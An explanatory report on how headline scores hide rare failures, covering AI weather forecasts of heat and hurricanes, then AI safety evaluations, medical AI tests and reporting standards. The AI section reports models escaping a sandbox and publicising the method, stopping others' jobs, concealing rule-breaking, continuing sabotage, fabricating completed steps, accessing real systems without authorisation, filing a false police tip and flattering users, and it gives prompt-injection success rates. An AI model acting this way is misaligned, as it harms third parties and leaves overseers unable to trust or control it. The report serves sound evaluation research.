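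Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because these models learn from the same historical data, but the later study found little sign of this for heat. WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number of records, and its probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed them were also reliable. Neither result would have been possible if its forecasts were strictly capped at the hottest temperature in the training data.

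Wessel and colleagues didn't test wind or cold. A good result for heat is weak evidence about storms, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it one of the easier quantities to predict. Olivetti and Messori's earlier *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* found that AI models were competitive on more moderate heat, cold and wind extremes, but that results varied by region and type of event.

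### Hurricane tracks and wind speeds

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones show both a large improvement and a remaining weakness. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several AI ensembles on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025, FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. FGN was also better at locating the strongest winds within a storm.

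But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak wind speeds, especially at short and medium lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Someone who saw only the 90% figure would not know that the model with the better tracks also made the storms too weak.

Even an average taken only around cyclones can hide this problem. For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around the cyclones than Nvidia's AI model FourCastNet 3, but it underestimated their peak winds by more for about the first six days. The CRPS combined seven quantities over the whole area, so underestimating the peak winds at the centre had little effect on the score.

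The AI storms are otherwise fairly realistic. In FGN's forecasts, stronger winds go with lower pressure in nearly the same way as in the reference data, so a statistical correction might fix much of the error. But Chalumeau and colleagues tested only cyclones that had formed, so their test would not have penalized a model for forecasting storms that never did.

Official hurricane forecasts are a tougher comparison, because human forecasters combine many models and adjust the result. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) gives the US National Hurricane Center's results for 2025. In the Atlantic, the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was better from two to five days ahead.

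DeepMind's model also did well on wind speed. In the Atlantic, it was about as good as the official forecasts at most lead times, in a season with three hurricanes of category 5, the highest category. In the eastern Pacific, it was the best individual model for the first two days, but specialised physics-based hurricane models were better after that. So AI models don't inevitably forecast winds that are too weak.

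ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 better than its physics-based model did, but had essentially no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Cangialosi and colleagues found that the physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill. Global models of both kinds can therefore be excellent at predicting a hurricane's track while being nearly useless for predicting its strength.

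The most dangerous errors occur when a storm strengthens quickly, because people then have little time to prepare. The National Hurricane Center calls it *rapid intensification* when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. It measures forecasts of these events with the *critical success index*:

$$\text{CSI}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

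False alarms lower this index as much as misses do, so it doesn't reward a forecaster for predicting rapid intensification every day. In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in the comparison and detected more of the events. These results are little evidence about DeepMind's model, because forecasters received it only partway through the 2025 season.

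DeepMind's model has continued to lead in forecasting hurricane tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September that DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate of the season so far in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the official ones. NOAA, the US weather agency, found that DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a category 5 storm in October 2025, were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones.

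None of these seasons shows what would happen with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data. Researchers can approximate this case by retraining a model without intense storms. Zhang and colleagues cite work with an earlier version of FourCastNet, which predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such events. Training on simulated storms might therefore help, since physics-based climate models can produce plausible cyclones stronger than any on record. Wessel and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models can predict cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and there may be too few such events to settle it statistically.

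## AI safety evaluations: better scores and the failures that remain

People who evaluate AI systems invent most of their test cases because they have no archive of past disasters like the decades of storm records that weather forecasters can check a model against. As a result, they can easily miss failures that nobody imagined.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the system card (a safety report) for a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that the model's behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. The company also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

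### The Mythos Preview scorecard

Mythos Preview's capability results can be summarized as a win rate, as on a weather model's scorecard. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) lists 18 comparisons with the best published competitor, and Mythos Preview led in 17 of them (94%). Its median lead in those 17 was 13.1 points.

The alignment results were almost as one-sided. In Anthropic's main test, one AI model played users and simulated tools in 2,300 sessions, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and another scored the results on several dozen dimensions. Attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. On a test of coding habits, such as avoiding irreversible commands, the new model beat two earlier ones on all six dimensions. In a simulated production system with tempting but destructive shortcuts,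 it used one in only 0.3% of runs.

Another test scored how well models followed the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended values. Mythos Preview beat all earlier models on 8 of 15 dimensions and statistically tied with the next best on the other seven. Its win rate was 53% if only clear wins count, although it didn't lose on any dimension.

Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on one test run by an outside partner. The partner gave each model a record of AI safety research in which the model seemed to have begun sabotaging the work, then let it continue. A late version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In those cases, Mythos Preview's output contradicted its written reasoning, which suggests concealment, 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates makes apparently concealed sabotage about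 30 times as common in Mythos Preview (4.6% against 0.15%). The setting was artificial, because a model would normally have to start the sabotage itself, and Mythos Preview never did so in the partner's unprompted tests. But on a scorecard with several dozen rows, this result would count as a single loss.

### Reckless actions and how often they occurred

Most of the incidents that worried Anthropic happened during its own use of the model. Nearly all of them, including all the severe ones, involved earlier versions. In one, a researcher running a test asked the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer isolated from most of the internet, and send a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful.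 A few times, the model broke a rule and tried to hide it. In one of these cases, it obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate.

Anthropic gives frequencies for several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Stated frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to bypass network restrictions during training | about 0.05% of training episodes |
| Trying to get around restrictions in internal use | under 0.01% of completions |
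| Breaking a rule and trying to conceal it (earlier versions) | under 0.001% of interactions |
| Clearly dishonest actions (earlier versions) | under 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential data on externally accessible web pages | under 0.0002% of completions |

These numbers are hard to interpret without the totals behind them. A *completion* is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them to finish one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of going wrong, about 2% of tasks will contain at least one bad completion. Real incidents probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, which would make the true share lower, but a rate per completion always looks better than a rate per task.

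Anthropic also gives a rough count, "a few dozen significant incidents", which is easier to understand. It disclosed the failures at the start of its alignment assessment, but someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

### How a falling failure rate can raise the risk

Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing models to mountain guides. A skilled guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. It often works in ways that are harder for people to follow, and because it usually succeeds, they check it less.

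In terms of the failure rate *p*, the average severity *s* and the exposure *n*, the change in risk from an old model to a new one is

$$\frac{\text{risk}_{\text{new}}}{\text{risk}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the new model fails a quarter as often, but each failure does three times as much damage and people give it five times as many unsupervised tasks. The risk is then ¼ × 3 × 5 = 3.75 times as high. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 15 to keep the risk constant.

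An alignment test mostly measures the first factor, because it gives every model the same tasks and the same access. Anthropic reports that on all such tests, every version of Mythos Preview it used seemed less risky than Opus 4.6. The extra risk came from the model's capabilities and the access people gave it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the model's behaviour separately from the company's monitoring and security, because a model can cause serious harm on its own only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. It considers six routes to disaster, including sabotaged safety research and hidden flaws in code that could help a future model. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

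This conclusion is a judgement, because Anthropic publishes no estimates of severity or exposure that outsiders could use to check the multiplication. The direction of the argument is convincing, but the claim that the risk is still very low depends much more on trusting Anthropic's monitoring.

### Why testing missed the worst behaviour

Before using Mythos Preview widely for its own work, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of alignment testing. The tests found some warning signs, such as a tendency to fabricate completed steps, but missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic says the worst actions were rare, so finding them would have taken many more transcripts, and that they tended to occur in very long sessions, which are hard to imitate with a simulated user. It adds that the small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of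 real work, and that the short deadline led them to focus on blatant failures.

Anthropic later added tests based on real sessions in which a Claude model had behaved recklessly. This makes the tests more realistic, but Anthropic acknowledges that a new model that is just as reckless in different situations would look safer than it is. Any test built from past failures has this bias, so a falling failure rate may partly mean that models now fail in situations the test doesn't cover.

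The *Alignment Risk Update* distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, in which a model pursues bad goals in most situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in narrow, rare circumstances. A broad audit has a good chance of finding signs of coherent misalignment. A model with context-dependent misalignment may behave well in almost every test because it really is safe in those situations, so Anthropic relies more on monitored use for this kind. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, partly because a model that misbehaves only in a few contexts may never do so when it has a good opportunity to cause harm.

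A model could also deliberately fail only rarely, to avoid detection. Anthropic tested whether its models could take a particular harmless action at a specified low rate. They sometimes managed it when the prompt gave them an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it, but in more realistic conditions they almost never took the action. Mythos Preview was worse at this than two earlier models. Anthropic can't rule out that it underperformed deliberately, but considers this unlikely.

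Some critics reject the term "best-aligned". In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that Anthropic superficially trained away visible signs of strategic thinking about unwanted actions, and that those signs were warnings. Another critic in the same post would accept only the claim that the model scores high on alignment benchmarks. The critics have some support, since Anthropic found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main test suite. But monitored internal use isn't a test, and severe incidents there seem to have stopped after Anthropic changed the training. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real for the kinds of recklessness Anthropic knew about, but weaker evidence for kinds it didn't know about.

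### Mythos 5 and 5.1

Alignment scores haven't risen steadily since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model. Fable has extra safeguards for general release. The model was more capable than Mythos Preview but slightly less aligned. It took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, another recent model, and its answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Anthropic largely fixed those answers with new standing instructions in its chat app.

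Small changes in success rates can conceal large changes in failure rates. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests, compared with 95.41% for Mythos Preview. The share that it didn't refuse more than doubled, from 4.6% to 9.75%, which Anthropic describes as complying "slightly more frequently". Mythos 5 also succeeded more often at helping with legitimate security work, almost 100% of the time compared with 91% for Mythos Preview.

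Results for *prompt injection* depend heavily on the choice of test. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. All the figures below are attack success rates with the models' extended reasoning turned on, so lower is better.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
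| Expert attacks, at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, without safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Web browsing, with the existing safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Each model has the best result, alone or tied, in at least one row. In the first test, the three models differ only when the attacker gets many attempts. On web browsing, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic developed new safeguards in response that blocked every attack in the test. Anthropic had described Opus 4.8 in similarly mixed terms, as better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but somewhat easier to attack in several agentic settings.

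Anthropic also counts the scenarios in which any attack worked. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and without safeguards at least one attempt succeeded in eight of them. With safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of vulnerable scenarios rose to 11, an increase within the range of chance. A success rate below half a percent per attempt can hide the fact that a persistent attacker could get through in a fifth of the scenarios.

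Even the ranking of models can depend on the attacker's strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that one automated attacker succeeded in 9.3% of coding attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5. A stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. These figures are for the whole product. Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like cybersecurity work to an older model, and all the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A buyer who compared only the underlying models would miss this weakness.

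### Unintended actions on real systems

The September card also raised Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to a worse score. However, it has used these labels inconsistently. In June it had already called the risk from Mythos 5 "low", but in July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the same model's assessment as "very low".

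In the incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered those transcripts in August, while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

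Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, which is too rare for most evaluations to detect. Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that its main audit has little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together. The company also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught recent cases of this kind.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

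In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The mountain guide analogy therefore explains only part of the danger, since a weak model with access to the live internet can also harm people outside the test.

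No scorecard could have shown these failures, because no test was designed to detect them. They occurred while Anthropic was measuring something else, and the company eventually disclosed them. Because the exposure came from the evaluations themselves, even a model that no customer has ever used can have a record of real incidents.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Anthropic's reports cover only its own models. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks for AI agents, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

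They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately broken tools. They used these runs to calculate 12 metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. A task that an agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it never solves. A task solved four times out of five scores only 0.36. The measure is therefore mostly independent of accuracy, which is the intention, but it also means that a useless agent can be perfectly consistent.

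Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA some of the latest had become worse at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

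Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because violations are a "tail phenomenon". They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. By their formula, this agent would score 0.99 on safety. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, the catastrophes would lower the agent's overall score by only 0.0025.

The safety results are fairly encouraging. In the airline test, another language model checked each conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong payments, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and the most capable model from each company did best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem, and severe violations were rare.

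In this study, safety improved more clearly than reliability did, which suggests that progress doesn't always hide growing danger. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 conversations per model. Even if none of them contained a severe violation, the true rate could still be about 2% by the rule of three. The scorecard lists severe failures separately, so it doesn't hide them, but the test is too small to find most of them.

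### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A company can also release a bad model because its tests look good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to like agreeable answers, so ratings can reward flattery.

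Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

No test covered sycophancy, and at least one metric probably rewarded it. Users who enjoy flattery rate it higher, so a trial based on ratings could favor the sycophantic version. Adding more users would only have increased confidence in the wrong result.

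Sycophancy was also common and mostly mild, rather than a rare failure in the usual sense. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so if the flattery had led one user in 100,000 to make a harmful decision, 5,000 people would have been affected. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour, even when its trials look good.

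### A high rank and a high rate of guessing

Sometimes a failure is visible only to people who look beyond the headline score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". In November 2026, it announced in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached second place. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, the model at its maximum effort setting guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting it didn't know.

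The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

Rates varied widely among other leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon was at the top of the index at the time, so good general performance doesn't require frequent guessing.

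A model with a higher hallucination rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so it is wrong on 11.8% of all questions. A more cautious model answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on only 25% of the rest, but it is wrong on 15% of all questions. Estimating how often a model will mislead its users therefore requires its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

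A single score that combines right and wrong answers can hide an increase in errors. Anthropic calculates a net score by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. It reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. If a model goes from 60 right and 20 wrong answers out of 100 to 65 right and 25 wrong, its net score stays at 40 while its errors increase by a quarter. The extra right answers may be worth the extra errors to someone who can check the answers, but not to someone who acts on them immediately.

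The firm that publishes the composite index also reports this failure, but someone choosing a model for legal research only by its rank on the index could easily miss it.

### Medical advice

Some evaluations of medical AI count the categories a system wins, and others count its dangerous errors. The best-known example of the first kind is the evaluation of AMIE, a Google research system that talks to patients about their symptoms. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 159 invented cases and consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then rated the consultations on 32 axes, such as the quality of the diagnosis and treatment plan, and the actors rated them on 26, such as politeness and honesty.

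AMIE did better than the physicians on 30 of the 32 axes that specialists rated and 25 of the 26 that actors rated, so its win rates were 94% and 96%. It also diagnosed the cases more accurately. These results are impressive, but the physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

The axes overlap, since a clear, friendly conversation is likely to improve many ratings at once. If AMIE had given dangerous advice in three of the 159 cases and excellent advice in the rest, it could still have won on nearly every axis, although nothing indicates that it gave dangerous advice.

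Newer comparisons often measure diagnostic accuracy directly. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests to diagnose simulated cases. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Accuracy is easier to interpret than a count of the axes on which a system wins, but it counts all wrong diagnoses equally.

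OpenAI's HealthBench test can score a model on the worst of several answers to the same conversation. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for harmful or misleading content. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, averaged 60%, but its score fell by about a third when only the worst of 16 answers to each conversation counted.

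This score doesn't separate weak answers from dangerous ones. Suppose the criteria for a conversation include 40 positive points. An answer that earns 36 of them but loses 10 for recommending something harmful gets 26 out of 40. A harmless answer that leaves out 14 points' worth of useful information gets the same score.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts severe errors instead. The study tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model. About 77% of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An evaluator who only searches the answers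 for harmful statements would miss most of these errors.

In this study, the models' safety correlated at only 0.61 to 0.64 with their scores on existing benchmarks of general ability and medical knowledge. Those benchmarks therefore account for about 40% of the differences in safety, so a hospital that chose the model with the best exam results could get one that makes more severe errors than a lower-scoring model.

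However, models sometimes do better than humans when severe errors are counted. In NOHARM, the best models scored about 10 percentage points higher than generalist physicians on the study's safety score. But the study had only 100 cases, too few to compare models and physicians on errors that harm one patient in 10,000.

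## Which reporting rules would expose rare failures

An evaluator who has calculated a win rate already has most of the numbers that would reveal a rare failure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Readers can judge such a claim only if they know what the set contained and how the model failed on it.

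### Eight disclosures

Each way of hiding a failure has a disclosure that would bring it to light:

| How a failure stays hidden | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses the targets after seeing the results | A list of targets fixed before testing, with a reason for every exclusion |
| The report leaves out some of the losses | The full table |
| A win by a hair counts as much as a disastrous loss | The size of each difference, in its original unit |
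| One large loss sits among hundreds of small wins | The worst targets, by name |
| The average absorbs a few terrible cases | A tail measure, and the number of failures at each level of severity |
| "No failures" comes from a short test | The number of tests, and an upper limit on the failure rate |
| Hundreds of wins reflect the same strength | The effective number of targets |
| New failures cancel out against old ones that the developer fixed | The cases that the old system handled and the new one fails |

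Most of these reporting rules take little extra work, because the evaluator only has to publish scores that already exist. Severity counts take more, since someone has to read and rate the failures. Establishing a low upper limit on the failure rate may require many more tests.

New failures are easy to overlook when the overall failure rate stays the same. If two versions of a system each fail on 5% of cases, the comparison shows no change, even if they fail on different cases. People who have learned to double-check the old version's weak spots then won't know to check the new one's. An evaluator can find these cases by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results one by one.

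Some new failures will be noise, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. The evaluator should rerun each prompt that produced a new failure several times and report how often the failure recurs. The evaluator should not drop every failure that doesn't recur, because a dangerous answer matters even if it appears only one time in ten.

### One claim rewritten

Suppose a pharmacy chain replaces the AI model that answers its customers' questions, and announces that the new version is "better on 95 of 100 targets". A full report on the same invented test might read:

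1. The company fixed the 100 targets before testing: ten quality ratings in each of ten subject areas. It left out an eleventh area, doses for children, because its pharmacists disagreed about too many of the correct answers.
2. Both versions answered the same 20,000 customer questions. The new one did better on 95 targets and worse on five, and the full table is attached.
3. The median change was a 3% improvement, and the largest loss was 38%.
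4. All five losses concern drug interactions. The worst is the number of wrong answers in that area, which rose from 84 to 116 out of 4,000.
5. The ratings overlap, so the 100 targets carry about as much information as 12 independent ones.
6. Minor errors fell from 820 to 610 and serious errors from 34 to 31. Life-threatening errors rose from zero to three, all about drug interactions.
7. Counting a minor error as 1 point, a serious one as 10 and a life-threatening one as 100, the worst 1% of answers now average 3.9 points, up from 2.5.
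8. The 95% upper limit on the rate of life-threatening errors is 1 in 2,600 for the new version and 1 in 6,700 for the old one.
9. The new version corrected 400 of the old one's errors and made 190 new ones, including all three life-threatening errors.
10. The company had set two conditions for release. Wrong answers about drug interactions could rise by at most half a percentage point, and the upper limit for life-threatening errors had to be below 1 in 5,000. The new version failed both.

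The original claim is still true, but few customers would read it the same way after seeing the sixth line.

Three errors from the new version and none from the old don't prove that the new version is more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to come from either version, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three came from the new one. But a pharmacist who reads the three answers may see that they share a cause, such as a confusion between two drugs with similar names, and that would be much more informative than a significance test on three cases.

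### Conditions that no gain can offset

The company could have combined everything into one weighted score instead of setting conditions. With the points from the seventh line, the old version's errors add up to 1,160 points and the new version's to 1,220, so the old version wins narrowly. But the new version would win if a life-threatening error counted for fewer than 80 points instead of 100, and it's hard to see how anyone could justify choosing 100 over 79.

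Under any weighted average, enough small gains can offset a catastrophic failure, and giving that failure a higher weight only raises the number of gains needed. If the developer removed another 100 minor errors, the new version would be ahead again, even though it still made the same three life-threatening errors.

A separate pass condition prevents this trade. For each critical target *j*, the evaluator fixes a limit $L_j$ in advance and calculates an upper confidence limit $U_j$ on the harm. The system passes only if

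$$U_j\le L_j\quad\text{for every critical target } j$$

The condition excludes results on other targets, so good results there can't compensate for a failure. The limit can be absolute, like the 1 in 5,000 above, or relative to the old system, in which case the condition is a non-inferiority test.

Like any intersection–union rule, this one also rejects some good systems. A harmless system with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent conditions passes all of them about 1% of the time. With three conditions, its chance is 51%. Dividing the same testing budget among three targets instead of 20 also gives each target almost seven times as many cases. In a typical non-inferiority test, a harmless system would then be almost certain to pass. It's therefore much better to test a few critical targets with large samples than many with small ones.

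Sample size matters even more for rare failures. Suppose a system's true rate of life-threatening errors is 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the pharmacy's limit of 1 in 5,000. In a test of 20,000 questions, a single error raises the upper limit on its estimated error rate to about 1 in 4,200, so the system passes only if it makes none, which happens 37% of the time. In a test of 100,000 questions, it can make up to 12 errors and still pass, so it has over a 99% chance of passing.

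A failed condition doesn't have to stop the whole release. The pharmacy could use the new version for nine subject areas and keep the old one for drug interactions. In those nine areas the new version made no life-threatening errors in 16,000 answers, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 5,300, just within the allowed limit. But the company would be choosing this split after seeing the results, so it should confirm the split on new questions first.

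Choosing the critical targets still requires judgement. Irreversible harms are the obvious candidates, but a condition protects only against the failures someone listed, so the full table still matters.

### AILuminate

Existing standards for AI tests cover parts of this. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts failures directly. It uses several AI models together to check whether each response violates its rules. Most grades compare the system's violation rate with that of a reference MLCommons builds from two of the safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

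| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |

The lower four grades have the same weakness as a win rate, because they depend on the reference system. If the reference system violates the rules in 4% of its responses, a system that violates them in 1.9% is graded "Very Good". The top grade is better for exposing rare failures because it sets an absolute limit.

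MLCommons also grades each type of hazard separately, which can reveal problems that the overall grade hides. Suppose a test has 12 equally large hazard categories, and a system violates the rules in 0.05% of responses in 11 of them and 0.6% in the twelfth. Its overall rate is 0.096%, which earns an "Excellent", although its rate in the twelfth category is 12 times its rate in each of the others.

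However, a mild violation counts as much toward a grade as a response that could get someone killed. The first version from MLCommons also excluded hazards that emerge only in long or repeated conversations.

A limit of 0.1% is also hard to verify. If a system produces no violations on 1,000 prompts in a category, its true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. And if the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a system with no violations would have a measured rate of 0.1%. AILuminate's prompts deliberately concern hazards, so the violation rate in everyday use should be far lower than on the test.

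### NIST and the international network

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, which would let readers find new failures themselves. It also says that high-stakes assessments may focus on the best or worst behaviour, but treats this as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability, quotes both passages.

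The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. They also want evaluators to release transcripts of what agents did, because final accuracy scores don't show violations such as wrong charges and refunds.

Their requests seem right for exposing rare failures, though publishing every transcript may be impractical when the test data contain private information. A related NIST report, AI 800-3, offers better ways to calculate the uncertainty of a model's score and demonstrates them on 22 language models. These methods help readers decide whether a difference in accuracy is real, but a more precise average still hides rare failures.

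Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, issued joint guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start and to use enough varied test items. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the two subjects on which a reader worried about rare failures most needs guidance.

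Evaluators who automate their grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can check a multiple-choice answer much more easily than it can judge whether a piece of advice would have hurt someone.

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed checklist for companies that report whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers several rows of the disclosure table:

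- which results would show that a model does or doesn't have a dangerous ability
- what evidence would have overturned the report's conclusion, and whether the company wrote this down in advance
- the number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- which version of the model the company tested, and which safeguards were active
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

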